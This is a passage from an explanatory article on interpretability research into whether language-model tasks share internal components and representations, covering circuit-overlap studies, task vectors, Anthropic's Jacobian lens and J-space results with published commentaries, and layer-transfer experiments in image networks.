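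Replacing every component separately would take too long at this scale, so Li and Subramani estimated each component's importance from its activity and from how sensitive the answer was to it. They used two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which measure sensitivity differently. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they kept the top 10% of components. They defined the task's circuit as the components kept in at least half of the examples. They then set the circuit's activity to zero and measured accuracy on new examples.

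Their main measure compares the damage from a task's own circuit with the damage from the others:

specificity gap = (loss of accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit) − (average loss on the same task from ablating the other five circuits)

If ablating the addition circuit lowers the addition score by 60 points, and ablating the other circuits lowers it by 58 on average, the gap is 2 points. The "addition circuit" would then include little that addition needs more than other tasks do. Li and Subramani also measured consistency, the average share of an example's own circuit that belongs to the circuit for the whole task. They repeated all of these measurements with single MLP neurons instead of heads and blocks.

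| Units compared | Consistency, median (EAP-IG / RelP) | Specificity gap in points (EAP-IG / RelP) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% / 78.4% | 0.7 / 5.4 |
| Single neurons | 3.9% / 4.5% | 29.4 / 26.8 |

At the level of heads and blocks, ablating another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as ablating that task's own circuit. Addition was a partial exception. When Li and Subramani ablated only the components exclusive to addition, accuracy fell by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. For each remaining task, ablating its exclusive components hurt other tasks about as much as the task itself.

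Li and Subramani criticise the three earlier studies for treating common components as evidence of a common algorithm without ruling out that every task needs those components. The criticism is fair for the 78% figure, because the two-head overlap expected by chance is too easy a standard if some heads matter for nearly every task. But Merullo and colleagues patched only attention heads, whereas much of the overlap that Li and Subramani found is in MLP blocks, which make up over 93% of the EAP-IG circuits in the Gemma models. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits share 14 MLP blocks but only three of the model's 672 heads, and one of those heads mostly attends to the token that marks the start of the text. So heads may separate tasks better than MLP blocks do.

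The earlier studies also compared some unrelated tasks. Lan and Barez found that the circuit for names failed on sequences. Merullo and colleagues note that, in GPT-2 small, a published circuit for choosing a later year shares essentially no heads with the circuit for names. Their intervention on the colour task is stronger evidence than the overlap percentage because it tested a particular interaction between heads and produced the predicted change.

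The measured overlap also depends on the method used to find the circuits. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, on a scale from 0 (no shared components) to 1 (identical circuits), while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Changing the method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did, which makes it hard to speak of "the" circuit for a task. Some of the apparent sharing may come from EAP-IG selecting certain MLP blocks whatever the task.

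### Why the size of the unit changes the answer

An MLP block in Llama 3.2 3B contains 8,192 neurons. Suppose addition depends on 80 of them and science questions depend on a different 80. If a researcher treats the block as one unit, the two tasks overlap completely and ablating the block ruins both. The overlap drops to zero when each neuron is its own unit, and the researcher can then disable one task without affecting the other. Both descriptions are correct, but a researcher who looks only at whole blocks can't distinguish a mechanism that two tasks share from two separate mechanisms in the same block.

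Smaller units have the opposite problem. The neurons that matter for 3 + 4 may not be the ones that matter for 71 + 26. Few neurons therefore matter across enough sums to count as part of "the addition circuit", and those few are only a small part of what the network uses on any given sum. Li and Subramani's neuron circuits covered only about 4% of the important neurons in a typical example. Ablating these neurons still greatly reduced performance on most tasks, but it had no effect on indirect object identification, so the circuit for that task must have missed what the model uses.

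Sparse autoencoder features are one candidate for a unit of intermediate size. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Researchers train it hoping that each feature will have one meaning. Li and Subramani tested such features in one model, Gemma 2 2B. The features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent, so using them did not solve the problem.

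Overlap between parts can mislead in both directions, so even a perfect separation of neurons wouldn't show that two tasks have separate representations. In the hub network from the country example, the step that produces capitals and the step that produces languages use different neurons, but both depend on the same country vector. A researcher who compared only the neurons in these two steps would find no overlap and miss the shared representation.

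The size of the unit also matters to people who want to change a model. Li and Subramani warn that editing a whole weight matrix to correct one fact may affect many other behaviours that depend on the same matrix. They think their results apply less directly to interventions along a direction in activation space, which can leave the rest of a component's activity unchanged.

### Neurons for language and for reasoning

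Larger models show a coarser kind of specialisation, by kinds of task. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested six models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks. They grouped the tasks by the brain network that probably supports them in people:

- language (8 tasks), such as making a verb agree with its subject
- formal reasoning (20), including arithmetic, logic and short computer programs
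- physical reasoning (9), such as whether an object floats or sinks
- social reasoning (9), such as how someone feels after losing a competition

Each task consisted of pairs of prompts that differ slightly but need different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" needs "are", and "The key on the table" needs "is". For every neuron, Han and colleagues calculated

importance = (activity on the original prompt − activity on the alternative) × sensitivity of the answer to the neuron

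A neuron scores highly only if it responds differently to "keys" and "key" and this difference affects the choice of verb. The researchers added up each neuron's scores over a task's examples and kept the top 0.1% of neurons with positive scores.

Two tasks in the same group shared 12.9% of all the neurons selected for either one, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different groups. When Han and colleagues used an algorithm to sort the tasks into four clusters by overlap alone, the clusters largely matched the four groups.

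They then ablated the neurons selected for one task while the model performed another. They set each neuron to its value on the alternative prompt rather than to zero. This pushes the model towards the wrong answer.

| Neurons ablated | Average loss on other tasks in the group (points) | Average loss on tasks outside it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.46 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
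| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Language shows by far the clearest separation. The result for social reasoning was not statistically significant, so the evidence that it relies on a distinct set of neurons is weak.

Important neurons for all four groups are concentrated in the same middle-to-late layers, but each group mostly has its own neurons there, so the separation doesn't come from using different layers. Only the language tasks have a substantial number of important neurons in the early layers. Han and colleagues suggest that early layers analyze sentence structure and that later reasoning systems use the result.

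That would be an important case of sharing if true, but this experiment can't establish it. The researchers calculated importance only at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. A model does much of its processing of a passage at earlier tokens, and the four groups could share all of that processing without affecting the overlap figures. If the reasoning tasks depended on the selected language neurons, we would also expect ablating those neurons to hurt reasoning by more than half a point.

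The importance score also tends to miss general-purpose neurons, because a neuron with the same activity on both prompts of a pair scores zero even if the model would fail without it. Ablation with values from the alternative prompt misses these neurons for the same reason. Han and colleagues partly address this by setting the selected neurons to zero in one model, Qwen2.5-32B. The losses for language neurons were smaller but still concentrated within the group, at 8.5 points compared with 0.7 outside it. This test checks whether the selected neurons are specialised, but it can't reveal shared neurons that the score excluded.

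Specialisation also weakens as the selection includes more neurons. Overlap within a group is 5.4 times the overlap between groups for the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 1.4 times for the top 5%. Han and colleagues conclude that the most important neurons are the most specialised, although they note that the ratio would shrink somewhat anyway, because larger sets drawn from the same pool overlap more.

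Two checks make it unlikely that vocabulary explains the whole pattern, although physical tasks mention objects and social tasks mention people. Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2 small, which does well on the language tasks but fails the reasoning tasks. They found a division between language and everything else, but no clear division among the three kinds of reasoning. Measures of how similar the prompts are in meaning also recovered the four groups much less well than neuron overlap did. However, both checks address differences in the prompts, and the tasks also differ in their answers. The scores come from the position where the model produces its answer, so some of the neurons may be specialised for a type of answer, such as a number or an emotion word, rather than a type of reasoning.

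The specialisation is compatible with the shared heads and blocks in the smaller models. Han and colleagues looked only at neurons, and two groups of tasks can use separate neurons inside the same MLP block. They also added up scores over many examples, which identifies neurons that matter to a task overall. Given the low consistency that Li and Subramani found, many of those neurons may not matter for a given example.

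### The same heads with different information

The mover heads in GPT-2 Medium copy "Matthew" in one task and "Blue" in the other. Both tasks use the same operation, copying the token that receives the most attention, but different information passes through the heads. Something else in the network must determine what the heads copy, and researchers can sometimes isolate and move part of it.

In 2023, Hendel, Geva and Globerson described "task vectors", internal states that a model forms when a prompt contains several examples of a task, such as countries followed by their capitals. Such a state represents the task, and researchers can use it to make the model perform that task. Todd and colleagues reported in 2024 that a small number of attention heads carry a similar compact representation, which they called a function vector. Inserting it can make a model perform the task on new inputs.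 So a model can represent a task separately from its inputs, and the same components can presumably do different jobs depending on that representation.

Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, tested this by changing the task while keeping the facts the same. Each prompt lists three possible connections between points A, B and C, and states whether each connection is present or absent:

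- fact 1: A to B
- fact 2: B to C
- fact 3: A to C

The model might be asked whether there is a path from A through B to C, which depends on facts 1 and 2, or whether A connects directly to C, which depends only on fact 3. The researchers slightly changed one head's output and measured how later heads responded, keeping the facts and the weights the same for both questions. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, the smallest of their five models, switching from the path question to the direct-connection question more than doubled an early head's influence on one later head and changed its influence on another from negative to slightly positive.

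A change of question also changes the words in the prompt, so the heads might have been responding to the wording. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 14B, Mohapatra and Bassett therefore changed the task inside the model. They used two simpler questions, whether fact 1 is present and whether fact 2 is present. From a set of reference prompts they calculated

task vector = average activity when the question is about fact 2 − average activity when it is about fact 1

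In the reference prompts, both facts were present or both were absent. The two questions therefore had the same answer, so the vector could not include the difference between "true" and "false". The researchers then added the vector to the residual stream before layer 12 in prompts that asked about fact 1, from the position where the question names the fact to the end of the prompt. They subtracted it in prompts that asked about fact 2.

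After the edit, on all 512 prompts where the two questions have opposite answers, both models gave the answer to the question that wasn't in the prompt. On the 512 prompts where the answers agree, they still gave the correct answer. Random edits of the same size changed none of the answers.

The edit also changed which facts the later heads responded to. To measure this, Mohapatra and Bassett compared prompts that differ in only one fact. If E₁ is the average squared change in a head's output when fact 1 changes, and E₂ and E₃ are the same for the other facts, then

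share of the response due to fact 2 = E₂ / (E₁ + E₂ + E₃)

In one late Gemma head, E₁ fell from 16.4 to 0.14 after the edit and E₂ rose from 0.21 to 16.7. The share due to fact 2 increased by 97.1 percentage points, although the prompt still asked about fact 1. In the corresponding Qwen head, it increased by 91.8 points. The typical head in the later layers of both models also shifted strongly toward fact 2. Recording only which heads were active would have shown the same heads performing the same kind of function before and after the edit, but not that they now carried a different fact.

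The effect of one head on another also changed. For each prompt, the researchers made small controlled changes to an earlier head along two directions and recorded what happened in a later head. If aₖ is the change in the earlier head for direction k and bₖ is the resulting change in the later one, they summarised the connection as a matrix

M = ½ (b₁a₁ᵀ / ‖a₁‖² + b₂a₂ᵀ / ‖a₂‖²)

Multiplying M by any change in the earlier head gives a prediction for the later head. Each prompt has one matrix M before the task edit and another after it. If the connection worked the same way in both tasks, the average of the two matrices should predict about as well as the matrix for the current task.

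Mohapatra and Bassett tested this on new changes, replacing the earlier head's output with its output from a prompt where one fact was different. Compared with the average matrix, the matrix for the current task reduced the squared prediction error by 53.6% in Gemma and by 5.0% in Qwen. The reduction is much smaller in Qwen partly because neither matrix predicts well there. Compared with predicting that the later head won't change, the matrix for the current task removes about 82% of the error in Gemma but only 19% in Qwen.

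The researchers also had to measure a new matrix for every prompt, so they have not shown that they can predict how heads will interact on a prompt they haven't already probed. They tested prediction on only one pair of heads in each model, using very short, artificial prompts. Restoring a single selected head to its state before the edit reversed less than 2% of the change in the answer. The heads' new behaviour is good evidence that the task changed what they carry, but these particular heads are a small part of what produces the answer.

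Two tasks that use the same part of a network therefore don't necessarily use the same content. Both tasks use the head in Gemma, but it carries fact 1 in one and fact 2 in the other. An ablation study would count the head as shared, but if we take its content to be the fact it carries, it doesn't meet the definition of a shared representation.

The head may instead carry something more abstract, such as whether the requested fact is true. Both tasks would then use the same variable, and an earlier part of the network would decide which fact sets its value. The similar sizes of the responses before and after the edit (16.4 and 16.7) fit this idea, but they don't show that "present" corresponds to the same direction for both facts. A researcher could test this by copying the heads' outputs from a prompt about fact 1 into a prompt about fact 2 and checking whether the answer changes to match.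 The test would probably have to include many heads at once, because each has so little effect alone.

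## Can one internal variable feed many different computations?

One internal variable can feed several different computations, and the clearest examples so far are countries in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The results are weaker for months and animals, and weaker still for small numbers. Some facts also seem to have a second encoding that serves only one kind of output. Most of the evidence, including the France-to-China swap, comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026.

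Gurnee's group found a direction for each concept, changed the activity along that direction, and checked which answers changed. They did this rather than count shared heads because one head can carry different facts in different tasks, so a count could not have settled the question.

### How the Jacobian lens works

The Jacobian lens (J-lens) calculates how a small change to the residual stream at a given layer affects, on average, the words the model is likely to say, either immediately or later in the text. It does this for every direction of change at once.

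Let h_ℓ,t be the vector at layer ℓ and token position t, and let h_final,t′ be the vector after the last layer, at the same position or a later one. If we add a small change δ to h_ℓ,t, then

change in h_final,t′ ≈ (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) δ

The term in brackets is a Jacobian, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j gives the change in the i-th number of the final vector per unit change in the j-th number of the earlier one. The equation is approximate because the layers in between are nonlinear.

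A Jacobian from a single prompt depends heavily on that prompt. If the text asks for a capital, activity that represents France pushes the model towards "Paris", and if it asks for a language, the same activity pushes towards "French". The researchers wanted the general tendency to say a word, so they averaged:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The average runs over all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. It gives one square matrix per layer.

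The last step uses the unembedding matrix W_U, the model's own matrix for turning the final vector into a score for each token. Multiplying the two gives W_U J_ℓ, which has one row per token in the vocabulary. The row for "France" is a direction v_France at layer ℓ, and it is the direction in which a nudge most increases the score for "France", on average over contexts. To read a state h, we take the dot product of h with every row and list the tokens with the highest scores. (The full version also applies the model's normalisation step and a softmax.)

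Two older methods produce similar lists. The logit lens applies W_U to a middle layer, as if J_ℓ were the identity. This works well only in later layers. The tuned lens trains a map for each layer to predict the model's final output. On a prompt where the model has to work out "Mars" before it can answer "red", the tuned lens gives "red" from an early layer onwards, while the J-lens gives "Mars" first. Swaps along J-lens directions also changed answers more often than swaps along directions from either older method.

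For the swap itself, the researchers find the coefficients c_F and c_C for which c_F v_France + c_C v_China comes closest to h. They then exchange the two coefficients:

h′ = h + (c_F − c_C)(v_China − v_France)

If France had a coefficient of 5 and China a coefficient of 1, France now has 1 and China has 5. The part of h perpendicular to both directions stays the same.

### What counts as the J-space

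The vocabulary contains more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so combinations of J-lens vectors can produce any state at all. Calling an activation "a combination of J-lens vectors" therefore tells us nothing unless we limit the combination. The J-space is the set of vectors x that we can write as

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k v_k, with every a_i ≥ 0

where the v's are any k of the J-lens vectors and k is usually no more than 25. Suppose there were three arrows on a flat sheet, pointing in different directions. By combining all three we might reach every point on the sheet, but if we can use only one arrow at a time, we can reach only the points along three lines. The J-space has the same kind of shape in many more dimensions.

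Any activation then splits into its J-space component, which is the nearest point in the J-space, and a remainder that lies outside it. The limit of 25 is roughly the number of J-lens vectors the researchers found active at one time, and they describe the choice as somewhat arbitrary.

### One swap under sixteen functions

To test whether many computations read the same vector, Gurnee and colleagues chose four kinds of concept: countries, months, animals and number words. For each kind they wrote four prompts that ask for different things, such as a country's capital or its continent, which makes 16 functions. Each kind had four concepts, so there were 12 ways to replace one with another for each function, or 192 trials in total. The swap covered every token position across a band of middle layers and was the same whatever the prompt asked. A trial succeeded if the model's top answer became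 the right one for the new concept.

The swap succeeded in 76 of the 192 trials at normal strength and in 101 when the researchers doubled the size of the change. Success varied widely by kind of concept. At normal strength, swaps between countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, while swaps between number words succeeded in none of 48. Swaps between months and swaps between animals together succeeded in 34 of 96 trials, with months doing better than animals. In most failures the model kept its original answer, although the new answer often rose in the ranking.

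Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space beforehand, as measured by the cosine similarity between the residual stream and the concept's J-lens vector in an unmodified run. Countries scored highest and number words lowest. So the model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may have a shared representation of "three" that doesn't align with the vector for the word. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

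The country result is close to what we would expect from the hub network. But v_France is an average over contexts, so it could combine separate codes for capitals and languages, as the averaged country direction does in the two-path network. The paper does not report searching for a narrower direction that changes only one of the answers.

An arithmetic example gives better evidence that later layers use these vectors as inputs. For the prompt "(4+17)*2+7=", the J-lens shows 21, then 42, then the answer, 49. When the researchers replaced 42 with 63, the model's top answer became 70, which is 63 + 7. When they replaced 21 with 63, the top answer became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Because 63 led to different answers depending on which intermediate result it replaced, its vector can't simply have pushed the model towards one fixed output. But swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect,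 so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space.

### How much of a concept does the work?

The lens might have found only one of several directions that would work equally well. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with two-hop questions, which require the model to work out an unstated fact before answering. For example, to say how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model must first identify the animal as a spider. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changes the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such prompts, swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

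Swapping the unstated concept, such as "spider", took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, such as "8". This suggests that later layers still had to compute the number of legs. If the vector for "spider" already contained a little of the vector for "8", so that swapping the animals changed the answer directly, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The researchers then built a direction for each unstated concept without using the lens. They averaged the activity over prompts that hint at the same concept in different ways and ask different questions about it, and subtracted the average over all the concepts. They split each of these probe directions into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 10–15% of the direction's variance. They swapped each part separately on 90 two-hop prompts.

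| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed as expected |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the two words | 60% |
| J-space part of the probe direction | 61% |
| Remainder of the probe direction | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space clamped | 6% |

Clamping holds the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values throughout the run, which stops later layers from converting the change outside the J-space into a change inside it. The remainder could still change more than a quarter of the answers without the clamp, but nearly all of this effect disappears once the clamp is applied. The simplest explanation is that information outside the J-space helps set the value inside it, and that the later steps of these questions read the value from there.

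In a similar experiment, researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. When they swapped the J-space part of a concept, the new word entered the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest of the concept. The J-space part contained only 6–7% of the concept's variance. However, the researchers scaled both changes to the same size, which compares the two directions fairly but enlarges the J-space part, relative to its natural size, almost four times as much as the rest.

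### The same fact in two places

The Spanish passage already shows that not every task reads its facts from the J-space, because a swap there didn't change the output on all of them. Gurnee and colleagues repeated that experiment with eight passages in different languages and four kinds of task. The swap affected two kinds of task, naming the passage's language and answering questions that depend on it. When Spanish was swapped for French, the model gave "Bonjour" as the word for "hello" and the franc as the pre-euro currency. These answers followed the swap on essentially every trial.

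The swap had little effect on the other two tasks, which were continuing the passage and saying whether it switches language partway through. After the swap, the model still detected the change of language when the researchers inserted a French sentence into the Spanish passage. The language's name appeared in the J-space about equally often in all four tasks, so a readout alone would have suggested that all four use it.

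The swap covered only the tokens of the question, so the model could still have attended to the tokens of the passage, where the J-space was unchanged, and picked up the original language from them. This experiment therefore shows that the tasks depend differently on the J-space at the question, but not that the model has a separate representation of Spanish for writing Spanish.

A second experiment avoids this problem. Many documents break their lines at a roughly fixed width, so a model that continues one has to keep track of how many characters the current line contains. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 eleven such passages and asked it to do one of three things:

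- continue the text
- say how long a line is
- give the first letter of the line's length written as a word

When the model continued one of these passages, it broke the line at about the right place, yet no numbers appeared in the J-space anywhere in the prompt. Swapping every number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties, at every position, did not move the line break. When asked for the length, the model answered "46", numbers appeared in the J-space at twenty positions, and the same swap changed the answer to "65". When asked for the first letter of that number, it answered "F", and the swap changed this to "S", which is correct for any number in the sixties. This last question is especially useful because the model never says a number. Across the eleven passages, the swap reliably changed both answers but not the line breaks.

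One fact can therefore have both a shared encoding and one tied to a particular output. The encoding in the J-space serves at least two tasks, reporting the length and finding the first letter of the word for it. The encoding that guides line breaks is outside the J-space, and changing the J-space doesn't affect it.

How private the second encoding is remains unclear, because the number in the J-space has to come from somewhere. If n₁ is the length that guides line breaks and n₂ is the one in the J-space, there are two possibilities:

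- copied: n₂ = g(n₁), so a question about length causes the model to convert one encoding into the other
- recomputed: n₂ = f(text), so the model counts again by a separate route

Changing n₁ would change the line breaks either way, but it would change the answer only if the model copies the value instead of counting again. In that case, n₁ would not be strictly tied to one output. The researchers write that the model can bring information into the J-space on demand, but they have not identified how.

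Another experiment shows that the two encodings can change independently. Telling the model to imagine that a JavaScript program was Python raised "python" in the J-space by several standard deviations. A probe for real Python code, with its J-space part removed, stayed within about one standard deviation of its normal value. Across four properties, including verb tense and capital letters, text that really had the property moved the probe by three to six standard deviations. Sometimes only the probe moved, as when a sentence in the past tense raised the tense probe by six standard deviations while "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. A monitor that read only the J-space would wrongly report the imagined Python as a property of the code and would miss the tense.

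### What fails without the J-space

Each of these experiments changed one concept, but Gurnee and colleagues also ablated much of the J-space at once. At every position, they removed the ten most active J-lens vectors, except those for words among the model's ten most likely next tokens. Without this exception, the ablation might simply have stopped the model from saying its answer. They tested three strengths of ablation, which differed in the layers they covered, on fourteen tasks.

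Five tasks were almost unaffected even by the strongest version: multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), finding the odd one out, locating an answer in a passage, classifying sentiment, and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Seven fell well below the level of an intact Haiku 4.5:

- decoding a Caesar cipher
- completing analogies
- summarising
- answering trivia questions
- two-hop reasoning
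- translating
- writing sonnets

Accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero under the strongest ablation. On school maths problems, the model lost much less accuracy when it could write out its working than when it had to answer directly, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

The researchers interpret the division as one between automatic tasks and tasks that need flexible reasoning, but answer format fits the results nearly as well. In all five unaffected tasks, the model chooses from a few options or finds the answer in the text, while in the seven damaged ones it has to produce the answer itself. Format can't explain everything, because continuing ordinary text also involves producing new words, and the ablation left most of the model's next-word predictions unchanged. But the trivia results fit less easily with the researchers' interpretation. Anthropic's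 *global workspace*, a plain-language summary of the research, lists recalling simple facts among the things the J-space is not involved in, which fits the exam results better than the trivia results. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can yet predict whether a given task will need the J-space.

A model can need its representation of a concept to avoid saying a word, but not to say it. For example, a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower implies France without naming it. The researchers asked the model either to name the country or to name a different one. After they ablated the vector for France in the earlier of the layers where the J-space is active, the model could still name France, but it failed about five times as often when asked to name a different country. The comparison used 63 items.

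With about 25 J-lens vectors, the J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variance in the residual stream at any layer, after subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain. The two-hop experiment shows that variance is a poor guide to importance, but most of what the model represents is still outside the J-space. Among the sparse autoencoder features the researchers examined, those outside the J-space mostly concerned syntax and bookkeeping, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation.

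### Do the weights favour these directions?

If many computations read the J-space, the weights should show it. For a direction v at one layer, Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly the next MLP block responds:

MLP gain = ‖MLP(v)‖ / median of ‖MLP(u)‖ over random directions u

J-lens vectors have a gain of roughly 10 in the middle layers, while the gain for directions that individual neurons write to stays near 1 throughout the network. The gain may differ in a real run, because a block normally receives the vector together with everything else in the stream.

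A few very responsive neurons could produce a high gain, so a high gain doesn't show that many parts of the network read a direction. The researchers therefore also compared each neuron's input weights with equal numbers of J-lens vectors and directions from neurons in neighbouring layers, to find which direction matched best. Before the middle layers, the best match was a J-lens vector for about 15% of neurons. In the middle layers this rose to 60–65%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This is evidence that many neurons read J-lens vectors, though the effect is much less dramatic than a gain of 10.

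An attention head's W_OV matrix converts what the head reads into what it writes. If a head relays the J-space between tokens, W_OV v should be large for J-lens vectors v, and the output for "France" should still point towards "France" more than towards other words. The researchers ranked all the heads in the middle layers on both measures and called the top 1% broadcast heads. As one control, they rotated the whole set of J-lens vectors, which keeps the angles between them but breaks their alignment with the weights. The heads they found for the rotated set scored much lower.

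Ablating the broadcast heads changed the J-space more than it changed the output. At the most affected layers, 67% of the top 25 J-lens tokens stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% after ablating random heads from the same layers. The most likely next token changed at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. The effect on the output was much larger when the researchers added a concept to the model's activity and asked it what it had detected. The model named the concept 54% of the time with the broadcast heads intact and 9% of the time without them.

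### Does the method favour its own conclusion?

J-lens vectors are, by construction, directions with a large average effect on what the model says, so it may not be surprising that they also have large effects on MLP blocks and attention heads. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long raise this objection in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited and published. They write that the apparent broadcast could result from how the lens selects its vectors, even if each vector has its effects in a different way.

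The objection seems strongest against the measurements of gain. Random directions, neuron outputs and rotated J-lens vectors are reasonable controls, but nobody selected them for influence on the output. A fairer control would use directions that affect the output equally strongly without corresponding to a word. The objection is weaker against the swaps, because selecting a direction that makes the model say "China" does not guarantee that the model will answer "Beijing" when asked for a capital. Butlin's group agrees that one could not have predicted the range of effects from the definition.

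Other results suggest that a J-lens vector does more than push the model to say its word. When the researchers added the vector for "lightning" to the user's message, the model reported lightning when asked what it had detected and did not say the word earlier in its reply. The J-lens was also the worst of the three lenses at predicting the model's next token.

Butlin and his co-authors distinguish three claims of increasing strength:

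- a privileged set: some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning
- a privileged stream: those representations also form a unified system, with common mechanisms for getting in and for affecting the rest of the network
- a global workspace in the full sense: the stream also connects specialised modules and broadcasts the same information to all of them

They find strong support for the set but only suggestive evidence for the stream. The broadcast heads would be the kind of common mechanism they mean, but the scores are averages, so each head might relay only a fragment of the J-space. The weaker claim is enough to support sharing, because "France" can feed several computations even if "France" and "42" reach the J-space, and affect later layers, by unrelated routes.

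Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache are more enthusiastic. They helped develop the neuroscientific theory that gives the paper its title, in which specialised parts of the brain exchange information through a common workspace. They think the use of one representation in many later computations closely matches the theory's idea of global availability. They also point out that their theory predicts dedicated workspace neurons, whereas the J-space is a set of directions in the same units that carry everything else.

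Dehaene and Naccache doubted that a workspace would hold 25 separate items, and suggested that many of the active vectors describe the same thing. This led the Anthropic team to give the model lists of unrelated words. Only about six words were present in the J-space at a time across all the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache also proposed testing whether the model needs the J-space to connect events across a gap. In the team's version of this test, the first word of a sequence determines the last, with other words in between. Preliminary results indicate that ablating the J-space harms the prediction over longer gaps but not when there is no gap.

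Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the lens favours "coherent features", directions in which a small disturbance grows as it passes through the network and has effects that line up. When they varied a task to make its features more or less coherent, the lens's response changed as their theory predicted. They argue that this bias explains earlier results with the lens, but take no position on whether it is related to a global workspace.

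The averaging step is part of the reason. If a feature raises a word's score by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, its average effect is zero and the lens does not detect it, but several computations could still use it. The position signal that Merullo and colleagues found in GPT-2 small serves two tasks, and it does not obviously make the model output any particular word. The share of variance in the J-space, under 10%, therefore does not estimate how much of a network's activity is shared.

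The lens also misses concepts that need more than one token. "Photosynthesis" appears only as the fragment "phot", and "prompt injection" as two separate words. Gurnee and colleagues built an alternative, the template lens, which averages the model's activity just before it would say a chosen word and contrasts this with its activity before other words. Using this lens to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven changed the model's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from Russian to German. On two-hop questions, J-lens swaps succeeded far less often as the unstated concept took up more tokens, while template-lens swaps worked about equally well at every length. Some failed J-lens swaps may therefore reflect a poor choice of direction rather than a lack of sharing. These could include the swaps of number words, even though each is a single token.

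The main results come from Anthropic's own models, whose weights outsiders can't inspect. The company has released its code and prompts, and an interactive version of the lens is available for open models. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model in a commentary. Hugging Face's explainer, *J-Space*, also sets out to reproduce a small example on an open model. Gurnee's group studied mainly large production models and does not know whether much smaller ones have an equally rich J-space, a weaker one, or none.

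## At what depth do representations become tied to the output?

Representations usually become tied to the output gradually, late in a network, and the depth depends on what the network learned to produce. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) made an early layer-by-layer measurement of this by moving layers between image classifiers in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*

Yosinski et al. (2014) randomly split the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into two halves, A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first n layers of network A into a new network, kept them fixed, and trained new layers on top to classify B. If the new network is as accurate as one trained on B from the start, the copied layers compute something that both tasks can use.

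Accuracy can also drop for a reason that has nothing to do with the content of the copied layers. Neighbouring layers adapt to each other during training, and new upper layers may fail to recreate the arrangement. To measure this, Yosinski and colleagues also copied the first n layers of network B, froze them, and trained new upper layers on B again. These copied layers already suit the task, so any loss must come from splitting the network. That gives two separate losses:

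- loss from splitting = accuracy of the original B network − accuracy with B's own layers frozen
- loss from specialisation = accuracy with B's layers frozen − accuracy with A's layers frozen

The original networks classified 62.5% of photographs correctly. Layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly. When the copy extended to layer 3, 4 or 5, most of the lost accuracy came from splitting the network, and specialisation became the main cause only at layers 6 and 7. Without the control, the features would have seemed to specialise earlier than they did.

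How specialised a layer looks also depends on how similar the second task is to the first. Two random halves of ImageNet are similar (each contains about half of the 13 kinds of cat, for example). When Yosinski and colleagues put man-made things in one half and natural things in the other, copying seven layers reduced accuracy by 25%, compared with 8% for random halves. Even with the man-made/natural split, the copied features worked better than random ones.

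This is a lenient test, because the new layers could learn how to use the old ones from about 645,000 photographs. Like a probe, it shows what another task could use, but it does not show that two tasks in one network depend on the same variable.

### Why the last layers can drop information

Suppose a network sees a coloured circle or square and has to name the shape. Let s be +1 for a circle and −1 for a square, and let c be +1 for red and −1 for blue. The early layers need colour, because the outline of a shape is where the colour changes. Once a later layer has computed s, the network has no further use for c. Say the last hidden state is

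h = (s, kc)

and the output reads only the first number. The loss is then the same for every value of k. If k is 1, someone could still train a new output to name the colour. If k is 0, the colour is gone from h and no new output can recover it. Training on shape labels allows the last layer to drop colour but doesn't require it.

The architecture affects whether information the output doesn't need, such as colour, survives to the last layers. In a plain stack of layers, each layer has to copy colour forward or it is lost. In a transformer, colour stays in the residual stream unless a later layer removes it. However, the final matrix of a language model has far more rows than the stream has dimensions, so almost any leftover direction shifts the scores of some tokens. Training therefore probably favours last layers that remove information that doesn't help predict the next token.

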